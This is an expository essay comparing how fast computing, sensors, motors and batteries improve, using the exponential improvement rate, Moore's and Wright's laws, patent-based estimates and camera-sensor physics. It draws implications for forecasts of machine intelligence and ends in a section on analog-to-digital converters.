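# How fast sensors, actuators and computers improve, and what that implies for the growth of machine intelligence

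## The question and how improvement is measured

Robots and other machines that act in the physical world combine sensors, actuators and computers. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as light, force or position into a signal. An actuator turns a signal and energy into force or motion; in most robots it is an electric motor with its gears. The computer uses the sensors' signals to work out what the actuators should do. Engineers have improved all of this hardware for decades, but computing has improved much faster than motors and batteries, and faster than many but not all sensors.

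The difference matters for forecasts of machine intelligence. Some people argue that capability grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Others argue that slow physical hardware limits capability however fast computers become. People often treat these as one claim, though either could be true without the other.

The H2, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is a small example of a robot whose computer improved while its listed joint torque and battery capacity stayed the same. When it launched in October 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a maximum joint torque, or turning force, of 360 newton-metres in the legs and 120 in the arms. According to Unitree, the standard computers were Intel Core i5 and i7 processors, with a far faster Nvidia module as an option on one version. In June 2026 Nvidia announced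 a research system that puts its fast Jetson Thor hardware inside the H2, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). Unitree lists the H2 Plus's onboard computer at 2,070 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, but the torque figures are still 360 and 120, and the battery still holds 0.972 kilowatt-hours.

Eight months of one company's catalogue is a poor basis for estimating a rate, especially as buyers could already order the faster computer. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses longer records. It gives yearly improvement rates of 0.363 for the number of transistors on a processor chip and 0.031 for an electric motor's power per kilogram. At those rates, a robot built ten years after its predecessor would have 38 times as many transistors in its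 processor and motors with 36% more power per kilogram.

Sensors, actuators and computers need different measures. The useful measures for sensors are sensitivity, resolution and the price of a given performance. For actuators, they are power per kilogram and torque density, which is the turning force per kilogram or per litre. For the batteries that power actuators, the useful measure is energy per kilogram. Computing power means the number of operations available per dollar, per chip or in total for training a model. These three computing measures grow at different rates, so a growth figure for "computing" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

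### The improvement rate

The standard description of technical progress is an exponential. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, write it, with the starting date set to zero, as

q = q₀·e^(kt)

where q₀ is performance at the start, q is performance t years later, and k is the improvement rate. Performance has doubled when e^(kt) = 2, which happens after ln 2/k years, or about 0.69/k. Growth over one full year is e^k − 1, slightly more than k itself because each month's gain builds on the last. A k of 0.33 therefore means 39% a year.

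| k | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times |
| 0.33 | 39% | 2.1 years | 27 times |
| 0.65 | 92% | 1.1 years | 665 times |

Some papers report k itself as a percentage. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), for instance, lists piston engines at 7.12%, which corresponds to growth of 7.4% a year. This error is negligible for engines but becomes serious for the fastest-improving technologies, near the bottom of the table.

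Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln q = ln q₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so a technology that gains the same percentage every year climbs the same distance every year. This steady growth is hard to see on an ordinary chart. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) plots the energy stored per kilogram on both scales. Nearly all the progress seems to have come after 1970 on the ordinary scale, but the logarithmic scale shows improvement going back to the 1880s.

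If the line on such a chart bends upward, k itself is rising. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) found this bend in all six measures of computing, storage and communication it examined, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. A constant k describes progress fairly well over a few decades, but less well over a century.

### From measurements to a rate

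Koh and Magee track how well a function is performed, such as storing energy or converting it from one form to another, whichever device performs it. They measure performance as output divided by the mass, volume or money it requires, for example in watt-hours per kilogram, per litre or per dollar. This lets a series continue when one device replaces another. Lithium batteries, for example, overtook lead-acid ones without any visible break in the long trend of energy per kilogram.

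For each period they keep only the best value on record, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of those values. Across eight measures of energy technology, this exponential fit accounted for 74% to 98% of the variation, compared with 18% to 68% for a straight line fitted to the raw values, though they caution that the two fits are hard to compare strictly. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting points in their 2011 study because old data has many gaps, and a list of world records remains well defined even if nobody tracked the rest of the field.

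A series of records cannot fall, and a technology that stalls adds no new points, so its line stops where it should flatten. The series can also have few points. Triulzi and Magee's full series for motors has 11 points and ends in 1993, and the one for processor chips has 12 and ends in 2006. Both rates describe the past, so a current forecast also needs newer evidence. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note that researchers have rarely if ever made such measurements for software, which leaves a gap in the evidence relevant to machine intelligence.

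The measured rate of improvement also depends on what performance is divided by. Koh and Magee found that the power an electric line carries, multiplied by the distance, grew by 13.2% a year from 1889 to 2005. Divided by the cost of building the line, it grew by 4.3% a year, because the higher voltages and longer distances that raised performance also raised the cost. They regard their cost estimates as unreliable but the difference as real. In the same data, which end in 2005, lithium batteries stored the most energy per kilogram, which matters for a walking robot, while lead-acid batteries still stored the most per dollar, which matters more for a building's backup supply.

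Different measures of the same technology usually improve at similar rates. For energy storage, the yearly rates were 2.8% per kilogram, 3.7% per litre and 3.1% per dollar, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* reports similar agreement across a wider collection of technologies. A large gap between two rates suggests that designers are sacrificing one kind of performance to improve another.

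Growth in the number of units produced is separate from improvement in each unit. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that solar panel production doubled roughly every three years, a growth rate of 0.23 a year. The price of a panel fell at a rate of about 0.10 a year. A factory that doubles its output of identical motors has not improved the motor, although the extra practice may make the next one cheaper.

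The measured rate of improvement also depends on whether we count only the device or the whole system it is part of. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found that the cost of wind turbines had fallen by 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, had not fallen. They expect the cost of electricity from wind to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which extrapolating the turbine trend alone would not show.

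### Improvement with time or with production

Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost y of any technology depends only on time t and falls exponentially: y = B·e^(−mt), where B and m are constants. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost depends on cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made: y = B·x^(−w). Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

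In their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula only to data from before some past year, forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula based on annual production alone did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters beyond the savings from large factories. Another formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

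Sahal's 1979 observation explains the near tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A·e^(gt), then solving for t and substituting it into Moore's formula gives Wright's law with w = m/g. For a product whose cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production doubles every three years, "10% a year" and "26% per doubling" describe the same decline. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential production in almost every case, so they could hardly distinguish the laws using their data.

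Separating the effects of experience and time requires a case in which production does not rise steadily. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when orders followed the needs of the war and output first rose and then fell. They found that experience and the passage of time mattered about equally. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, give more weight to time. Across 28 technologies, they found that performance improved exponentially even where patenting, their proxy for effort, did not grow exponentially. They would use experience curves only for a single design made in a single factory.

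Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) argue in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that Moore's law is more convenient and just as accurate when business continues as usual, while Wright's law is the one to use for judging a policy, provided that experience causes the fall in cost. Cheaper goods also sell in larger numbers, so falling costs may explain part of the correlation between experience and cost. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the choice between the laws an open question. In their forecast, solar electricity costs about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's, because installation cannot keep growing at its present pace once solar and wind supply most of the world's energy. For robots, Wright's law could instead give the lower cost, because a rush to build humanoids would make motor costs fall faster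 under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Both formulas give smooth curves, but real costs fluctuate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's plus a constant average change and a random shock. The older approach assumes that costs scatter around a fixed line, so they soon return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, a setback shifts the whole future path, and the trend continues from the new level.

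This changes how fast a forecast decays. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and a forecaster looks τ years ahead on the strength of m years of data, the expected squared error in the logarithm is approximately

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which adds to the forecast error with each further year. This term becomes the larger one once the forecast covers more years than the data.

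Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years on 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that actual progress was slower than forecast. They had excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement, so the result applies to technologies already known to be getting cheaper.

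Their solar forecast, based on 33 years of prices, had a central estimate for 2030 of less than a fifth of the 2013 price. One standard deviation either way multiplied or divided that estimate by almost three, and there was about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have so far mostly fallen inside their 95% ranges.

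Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with K roughly three quarters of the improvement rate, plus a little. Farmer and Lafond measured this on costs, so it is only a rough guide to transistors per chip or watts per kilogram. Suppose we apply it to the robot built ten years after its predecessor, with twenty years of data for each trend. The central estimate for transistors is a 38-fold gain, and the range within one standard deviation is about 8-fold to 175-fold. For the motors, the same range is a gain of 9% to about 70%. How much more processors will improve than motors is very uncertain, but even the low end of the range for processors is well above the high end for motors.

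## Improvement rates of computing, sensing and actuation compared

The best source for comparing computers with sensors and motors is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 28 technologies. Benson and Magee used its rates in 2015 to test whether patents indicate how fast a technology improves, and Magee and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the performance data in 2016. For each technology, the researchers chose a measure that reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They took values from scientific articles, trade magazines and industry reports, and fitted an exponential to the record-breaking ones. Where a series was long enough, they fitted only the points after 1976, to match the period of their patent data.

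The rates run from 3.1% a year for electric motors to 65.1% for optical communication. The table shows the rates relevant to robots, along with those for genome sequencing, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT). These last three are sensing technologies with records going back to 1980 or earlier. The measures come from Triulzi and Magee, and the last column shows the improvement each k would produce if it held for 20 years.

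| Technology | Measure | Full data series | k | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scanners | resolution, per second and per dollar | 6 points, 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 13,400 times |
| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 20 points, 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 5,650 times |
| CT scanners | resolution divided by scan time | 13 points, 1971–2006 | 0.367 | 1,540 times |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 12 points, 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1,420 times |
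| Electronic computation | computations per second | 19 points, 1943–2007 | 0.330 | 735 times |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 7 points, 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 350 times |
| Camera sensitivity | signal voltage per unit of area | 11 points, 1987–2008 | 0.156 | 23 times |
| Capacitors | energy per kilogram | 9 points, 1970–2005 | 0.146 | 19 times |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 13 points, 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 4.1 times |
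| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 24 points, 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 3.1 times |
| Milling machines | power divided by error in millimetres | 6 points, 1939–2012 | 0.034 | 2.0 times |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 11 points, 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.9 times |

Electric motors improved the most slowly of the 28 technologies, followed by milling machines, which cut metal parts to shape. At these rates, computation improves 735-fold in 20 years and a motor's power per kilogram improves 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grows almost 400-fold. No plausible error in the motor data would close that gap, because motors would have gained only a factor of 6 even if they had improved three times as fast as measured.

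The battery figure is less certain. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson estimated that energy per kilogram improves by about 3.4% a year. That is close to Koh and Magee's 2.8% and about half the 7.0% published a year later. At 3.4%, the energy batteries store per kilogram would roughly double in 20 years instead of quadrupling.

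Sensing has no single rate. The camera figure is less than half the computing one, while the MRI figure is well above it. Part of this spread comes from the way the measures are built. The MRI measure divides resolution by time and by cost, and when quantities multiply or divide, their improvement rates add:

k(resolution per second per dollar) = k(resolution) + k(speed) + k(cheapness)

Three components that each improved at the camera's rate of 0.156 would together give 0.468, almost exactly the MRI rate. The CT measure combines resolution and speed, whose rates of improvement averaged 0.18. The scanners may have improved quickly in several ways at once, but in none of them as fast as processors.

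Some of the scanners' gains come from computing. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray light passes through the body from many angles, and an MRI scanner picks up radio signals from atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field. A computer then calculates the image from these measurements. A faster processor or a better method of calculation can shorten the scan or sharpen the image with the same detector. The MIT series do not separate these gains from those due to better magnets and detectors, so their rates are for whole machines. Camera sensitivity is the closest the table has to a rate for a sensor alone, though cameras have also benefited from methods that the chip industry developed.

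The 28 technologies include no force, touch or distance sensors, and no gears or hydraulics. Magee and colleagues found that an exponential accounted for more than 70% of the variation in every case, including the sensors and actuators, but that the fit was never perfect, even where it was above 90%. The rates for MRI scanners and milling machines are also uncertain despite a good fit, because each is based on only six data points.

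### Computing since 2023

For the years after the MIT series, the most detailed figures on computing come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 and divided it by what the buyers paid, after inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% range 36% to 66%), or a k of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for electronic computation in the MIT data. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip does not rate higher merely for using less precise numbers.

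The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year fit that contains one such jump is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also a k of 0.40. An earlier Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general (k = 0.28) and every 2.07 years for the models used in machine learning (k = 0.33). None of these results suggests that growth in computing per dollar has slowed since the MIT data ended, although all of them use rated performance, which real programs seldom reach.

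Other measures of computing have grown much faster. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth in the total capacity of the world's AI chips. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates growth in the capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also reports growth in the computing power that developers use to train the largest language models.

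| Measure of computing | Growth per year | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 1.61 | 5.2 months |

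Most of the growth in total computing capacity came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Together, these increased the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold. A robot maker with a fixed budget for the onboard computer benefits only from the 2.5-fold improvement. A company that trains the robot's software in a data centre can also benefit from the growth in spending, for as long as investors keep paying for it. Because the k of 1.19 for total capacity includes this growth in spending, it is a poor comparison for the 0.031 for motors.

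Growth in the world's total AI computing capacity has slowed a little. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, while the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The rates differ because an agent keeps a long record of its work in memory, so the amount and speed of a chip's memory matter as much as its arithmetic speed. A Russian news account of the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that in a check on one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because Nvidia's next platform should be a roughly 2.2-fold improvement on the GB300, whereas the GB300 was an 8-fold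 improvement on the H200.

### Estimates from patents

Long performance records are rare for most of the sensors and actuators in a robot. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated improvement rates from patents instead. They defined a technology as the overlap between one class in the US patent system and one in the international system, which gave them 1,757 technologies covering 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015. They then calculated how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, meaning how often they lie on the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Among 30 technologies with measured rates, those with more central patents had improved faster, and the team used this relationship to estimate a rate for each of the 1,757 from its patents' centrality.

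Electric motors improve by an estimated 8.8% a year, and batteries, fuel cells and equipment for testing materials by 13.3%. The estimates are 19.6% for optical elements, 21.0% for instruments that measure electric and magnetic fields, 23.1% for medical diagnostics, 42.1% for image analysis and 42.6% for semiconductor devices. As in the measured data, motors rank lowest, most sensing falls in the middle and chips rank highest.

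Measurement technologies also improve at very different rates. Gauges for construction work are among the slowest technologies, at 3.1%. Software that measures and estimates what is happening inside an engine has an estimated rate of 176%, though this group has only 287 patents. All of the 20 fastest technologies depend on software, so a sensor's estimated rate seems to depend heavily on how much of the measuring a computer does.

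These estimates are very indirect, because nobody measured the performance of any gauge or motor to obtain them. The formula is approximately

k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

multiplied by a small correction, where X is the average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. Because X sits in the exponent, a difference of 0.1 in centrality almost doubles the estimated rate. Triulzi and Magee set the estimates from a closely related formula beside the measured rates. The patents implied 7.7% for motors, against a measured 3.1%, and 34.1% for camera sensitivity, against 15.6%. For electronic computation they implied 102%, against 33%. The MRI estimate was too low, at 34.3% against 47.5%. The researchers had also fitted their formula to these same technologies, so even the correct ranking is not independent confirmation. The estimates are good enough to suggest that motors are slower than most sensors, but not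 to say by how much.

The estimates for 1,757 technologies indicate how unusual computing's pace is, which the 28 measured technologies could not show. The average estimated rate is 19% a year, and more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 exceed the 36.5% that the researchers associate with Moore's law, and more than half of those belong to computers and communications. If these estimates are even roughly right, computing is the exception and motors are much closer to typical.

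### Exponential growth is not always fast

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber wrote *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* in the mid-2010s for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They collected counterexamples to the claim by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising. The price of static memory, a fast kind located close to the processor, fell much more slowly after 1990 than before. The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices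 then rose, and afterwards stayed fairly flat.

Their clearest case of a slowdown is dynamic memory, the main working memory of a computer. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years (k = 0.46). From 1998 capacity doubled every two years (k = 0.35), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (k = 0.17). The MIT rate of 0.432 for memory chips, based on data that end in 2007, does not reflect this slowdown.

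Muehlhauser and Rieber concede that Kurzweil knew about clock speeds and usually emphasised performance per dollar, which they found was still growing exponentially. They doubted this growth could continue, partly because chips were reaching limits on how many of their transistors they could power at once. Figures up to 2025 show that it did continue, at least for AI chips. The claim about computing per dollar has therefore held up well, although the broader claim about every aspect of information technology is false.

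Popular accounts also make the opposite mistake. *The Second Machine Age*, which Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, says that batteries, being chemical rather than digital devices, have not improved exponentially. In the MIT data, batteries follow an exponential slightly more closely than computation does, but they improve much more slowly (a smaller k).

Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that progress in chips has led people to expect too much of other technologies. He calculates that the technologies behind energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5% to 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate for chips. The efficiency of steam turbines rose by 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014. Corn yields have risen by 2% a year since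 1950. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) supports that figure with estimates of 1.2% to 2.4% a year from patents and field tests.

Motors, at 3.1%, fit Smil's description, but the MIT rates are higher for several other physical technologies: 5.7% for combustion engines, 7.0% for batteries and more than 9% for wind and solar power. The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. A turbine's efficiency can never exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, whereas watts per dollar have no such limit. Smil finds that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year between 1900 and 1958. The MIT measure for aircraft, which multiplies speed by the number of passengers, grew by 12.2% a year between 1926 and 1975. Physical trends can also stop. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the Boeing 707 of 1958.

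### Why the rates differ

Differences in effort, such as companies spending more on improving computers than motors, do not seem to explain why some fields improve ten times as fast as others. Benson and Magee found no statistically significant relationship between the number of patents in a field and its improvement rate, and in the larger survey by Singh and colleagues, the number of patents explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates. Patents are an imperfect proxy for effort, however, and a large rise in spending on motors might still speed up their improvement.

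Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation based on the technologies themselves. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, and each new idea becomes material for further combinations, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially at some rate K. If each idea takes part in one attempted combination a year, and a quarter of the attempts succeed, the stock grows at ln(1 + 0.25/2), or about 0.118 a year. In the model, every field draws on the same stock. Two properties of a field then determine how quickly its products improve:

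k = K × A/d

Here A describes how steeply performance rises when designers change a variable such as size, and d is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including that part.

The scaling exponent A comes from a power law. If performance is proportional to s^A, where s is the design variable, a 1% change in s changes performance by about A%. The model uses the absolute value of A because designers can shrink a part as well as enlarge it. A large A means each successful idea brings a large gain.

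Fewer ideas succeed in a product with a higher interaction number d, because its parts have more connections. When a designer improves one part, the change may damage the parts connected to it, and the designer keeps it only if the whole product gets better. Basnet and Magee build on an earlier model of this process, which implies that the number of ideas a product absorbs grows as the d-th root of the number available. If the number available grows 16-fold, a product with d = 1 absorbs 16 times as many, and a product with d = 4 only twice as many.

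The transistor has an unusually large A. If its length and width shrink by half, four times as many fit on the same area. A signal also has half as far to travel, so each transistor can switch twice as fast. For a transistor of size s, computations per second in a given volume are therefore proportional to 1/s² × 1/s, or s⁻³, so halving the size gives eight times the performance. The parts of a chip also interact relatively little, so designers can improve one block of circuits without redesigning the rest, as long as the signals between blocks stay the same.

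For contrast, Basnet and Magee use a combustion engine, whose power per litre rises at most in proportion to its size. An electric motor can be treated in the same way. Magnetic force acts on the surface of the rotor, the part that turns, and this surface grows as s². The force acts at a distance from the axis that grows as s, so torque grows as s³. Volume also grows as s³, so torque per litre does not depend on size. A smaller motor can spin faster and so deliver more power per kilogram, but it would then need more gearing to drive a robot joint, which turns slowly. To raise torque density, the designer has to increase the force on each square centimetre of rotor, with stronger magnets or more current. Torque rises only in proportion to either, so A is 1.

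The parts of a motor also interact strongly. More current heats the windings, the heat can weaken the magnets, and better cooling adds weight. A stronger magnetic field needs more steel to carry it. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent modules than chips that carry information. The machines' parts have to match one another for power to pass efficiently, and one part often does several jobs to save weight.

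Suppose that K is 0.118, the transistor has A = 3 and d = 1, and the motor has A = 1 and d = 4. The model then gives 0.354 for computing and 0.030 for motors, close to the measured 0.330 and 0.031. The match is not evidence for the model, because these values of d are guesses chosen to produce it. But the model can produce a gap of more than tenfold without extreme assumptions, from a threefold difference in scaling and a fourfold difference in interactions.

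The model has been tested little. It predicts that the variability of a field's improvement should be proportional to its rate, and Farmer and Lafond found roughly that in their cost data. Basnet and Magee also report support from a separate patent-based study of interactions. Their only evidence on scaling is the comparison of chips and engines, and they say that a proper test would need at least ten technologies. They also treat A as constant, which the history of the transistor contradicts. Since clock speeds levelled off in 2004, smaller transistors have increased computing mainly because more of them fit on a chip, which lowers the exponent from 3 towards 2. Chip designers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and a single variable for size cannot represent that change in design.

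### Growth that another industry pays for

The model lets every field draw on the same ideas, but a field can also buy finished products from a faster one. In *Robotics*, a set of slides from 2008, Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, described three ways exponential growth can arise. He suggested that a technology may improve in proportion to how many people already use it. A well-known trend such as Moore's law may give every company a target and a deadline. Or somebody else may be driving the growth, in which case "you get to hop on it for free".

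Robot makers have depended heavily on growth of this last kind. Brooks's list of trends they could use covered processors, onboard memory, wireless bandwidth, and cheaper sensors such as cameras and the collision detectors in cars, but not motors or gears. The customers who paid for better image sensors mostly wanted cameras and phones, and robot makers benefited. They have had no comparable source of motors that double in performance every two years.

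Borrowed growth can still raise the performance of the whole machine. Brooks compared a robot cart from 1979, which took six hours to travel 20 metres, with a robot vehicle from 2005 that covered 200 kilometres in the same time. That is a factor of 10,000 in 26 years, or a k of 0.35, about the same as for computation. Two hand-picked machines are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between them cannot have come from motors and engines, since ordinary cars could already drive that far in six hours in 1979. The robots had lacked the ability to sense the road and decide where to go.

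A field that relies on growth in another industry has no control over how long that growth lasts. In the same slides, Brooks noted that the storage in a $400 iPod had been doubling every year, and extrapolated to 40 petabytes, or 40 million gigabytes, by 2025. He concluded that future robots could carry enormous databases without a network connection. No $400 device has come near 40 petabytes of storage.

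## How fast sensors improve, and what limits them

A sensor can become cheaper, take more measurements, or measure more accurately. A camera maker, for example, can lower the price, fit more pixels on the chip, or build pixels that record brightness with less error. Price and the number of measurements have often improved about as fast as computing, because sensor makers use the chip industry's methods for mass-producing small parts. Accuracy has usually improved more slowly, because it depends on how much light or electric charge each measurement uses.

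Extra measurements can improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. If a sensor's errors are random and independent, averaging n measurements of the same thing reduces the error by a factor of √n. Four measurements halve the error, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. If the number of measurements grows at a rate k, accuracy therefore improves at only k/2. At computation's rate of 0.33, the number of measurements doubles every 2.1 years, but the error halves only every 4.2 years.

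### Cameras

Wiley (2003), in *Digital Photography*, fitted a curve to the launch price per pixel of digital cameras. The curve predicted that this price would fall at least eightfold between 2004 and 2010, which is a halving every two years (k = 0.35) and slightly faster than computation improves. At that rate, a 12-megapixel camera would cost about $100 by 2010, when an 8-megapixel one had just come out at $999. This was an enthusiast's forecast from a few years of data, and many cameras had no recorded launch price, but by 2010 shops did sell 12-megapixel compacts for around $100. In the MIT data, camera sensitivity improved at less than half the rate Wiley predicted for price per pixel (k = 0.156).

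To fit more pixels on a chip of the same size, manufacturers made them smaller, and a smaller pixel collects less light. Light arrives as photons at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average is typically wrong by about √N. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

N/√N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Halving its width cuts its area to a quarter, so it collects 2,500 photons and the ratio falls to 50. Quality Magazine explains that small pixels can also store fewer of the electrons that photons release, so even in bright light their noise is a larger share of the signal.

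Diffraction limits how much detail the extra pixels can record. Light waves spread out when they pass through the opening of a lens, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small disc. The radius of the disc is

R = 1.22 × λ × F

where λ is the wavelength and F is the lens's f-number, its focal length divided by the width of its opening. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.555 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so a lens with an f-number of 2.8 gives a radius of 1.9 micrometres. Pixels much smaller than the disc mostly record the same blur several times.

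Researchers understood both limits early. Catrysse and Wandell (2005), in *Roadmap for CMOS image sensors*, simulated how photon noise and diffraction would affect images as pixels shrank. Farrell, Feng and Kavusi (2006) extended the analysis to colour sensors and to other pixel properties, such as the share of photons a pixel detects. Manufacturers kept shrinking pixels anyway. A contributor to *pixel size limit?*, a discussion on the photography site DPReview, recalls camera designers saying around 2000 that diffraction would prevent pixels from ever shrinking below 2 micrometres. Another contributor reports from a workshop of image-sensor engineers that development of 0.56-micrometre pixels was going well, and that pixels below 0.5 micrometres might follow within about five years.

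*Comprehensive Survey of CMOS Image Sensor (CIS) Technology Trends*, an unsigned online overview, gives the current pixel size as 0.56 micrometres, about the wavelength of green light. In a typical phone lens with an f-number of 1.8, diffraction spreads a point of light into a disc with a radius of 1.2 micrometres, which covers about 15 such pixels. The overview also lists a 200-megapixel Sony sensor from 2025 that places each colour filter over a block of 16 pixels. In dim light, the camera can add up the signals from each block to produce a less noisy 12.5-megapixel image. In bright light, it can use the pixels separately, which helps with digital zoom. The number of pixels has kept growing, but the number of useful measurements depends on the light and the lens.

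Engineers have nearly eliminated read noise, the error that a pixel's electronics add when they read out its charge. The same overview puts the lowest read noise at about 0.15 electrons, though achieving this requires more complicated circuits. A pixel that has collected 100 photons has photon noise of about 10 photons, so a better circuit would hardly help at that light level. Improvement then requires more photons, from a wider lens, a longer exposure or a brighter scene.

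Cameras can still gain sensitivity, because the colour filters on most of them absorb roughly two thirds of the light. RedShark News' *Digital image sensors*, which summarises a review of nearly 60 years of the technology, mentions "color routers", tiny structures that steer each colour to the right pixel instead of absorbing the others. A perfect router could roughly triple the light collected, but this gain could happen only once, since no sensor can detect more photons than reach it. According to the review, sensors that count individual photons will probably also become mainstream.

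Camera makers have also used smaller transistors differently from processor makers. As transistors shrank, they made pixels smaller and kept three or four transistors in most of them. Fossum, who pioneered the type of image sensor now in almost every phone, had expected them to add more circuitry to each pixel. Manufacturers can now add computing to the camera more easily by stacking a layer of processing circuits under the light-sensitive layer, an advance that RedShark News also describes. Stacking speeds up the processing of each image but doesn't increase the light the sensor collects.

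### Turning signals into numbers

A microphone or force sensor usually produces a voltage, while a computer needs numbers. An analog-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to one of 2^N levels, where N is the number of bits. Eight bits give 256 levels and sixteen give 65,536. Nearly every sensor in a robot needs a converter, so a limit on converters affects many kinds of sensing.

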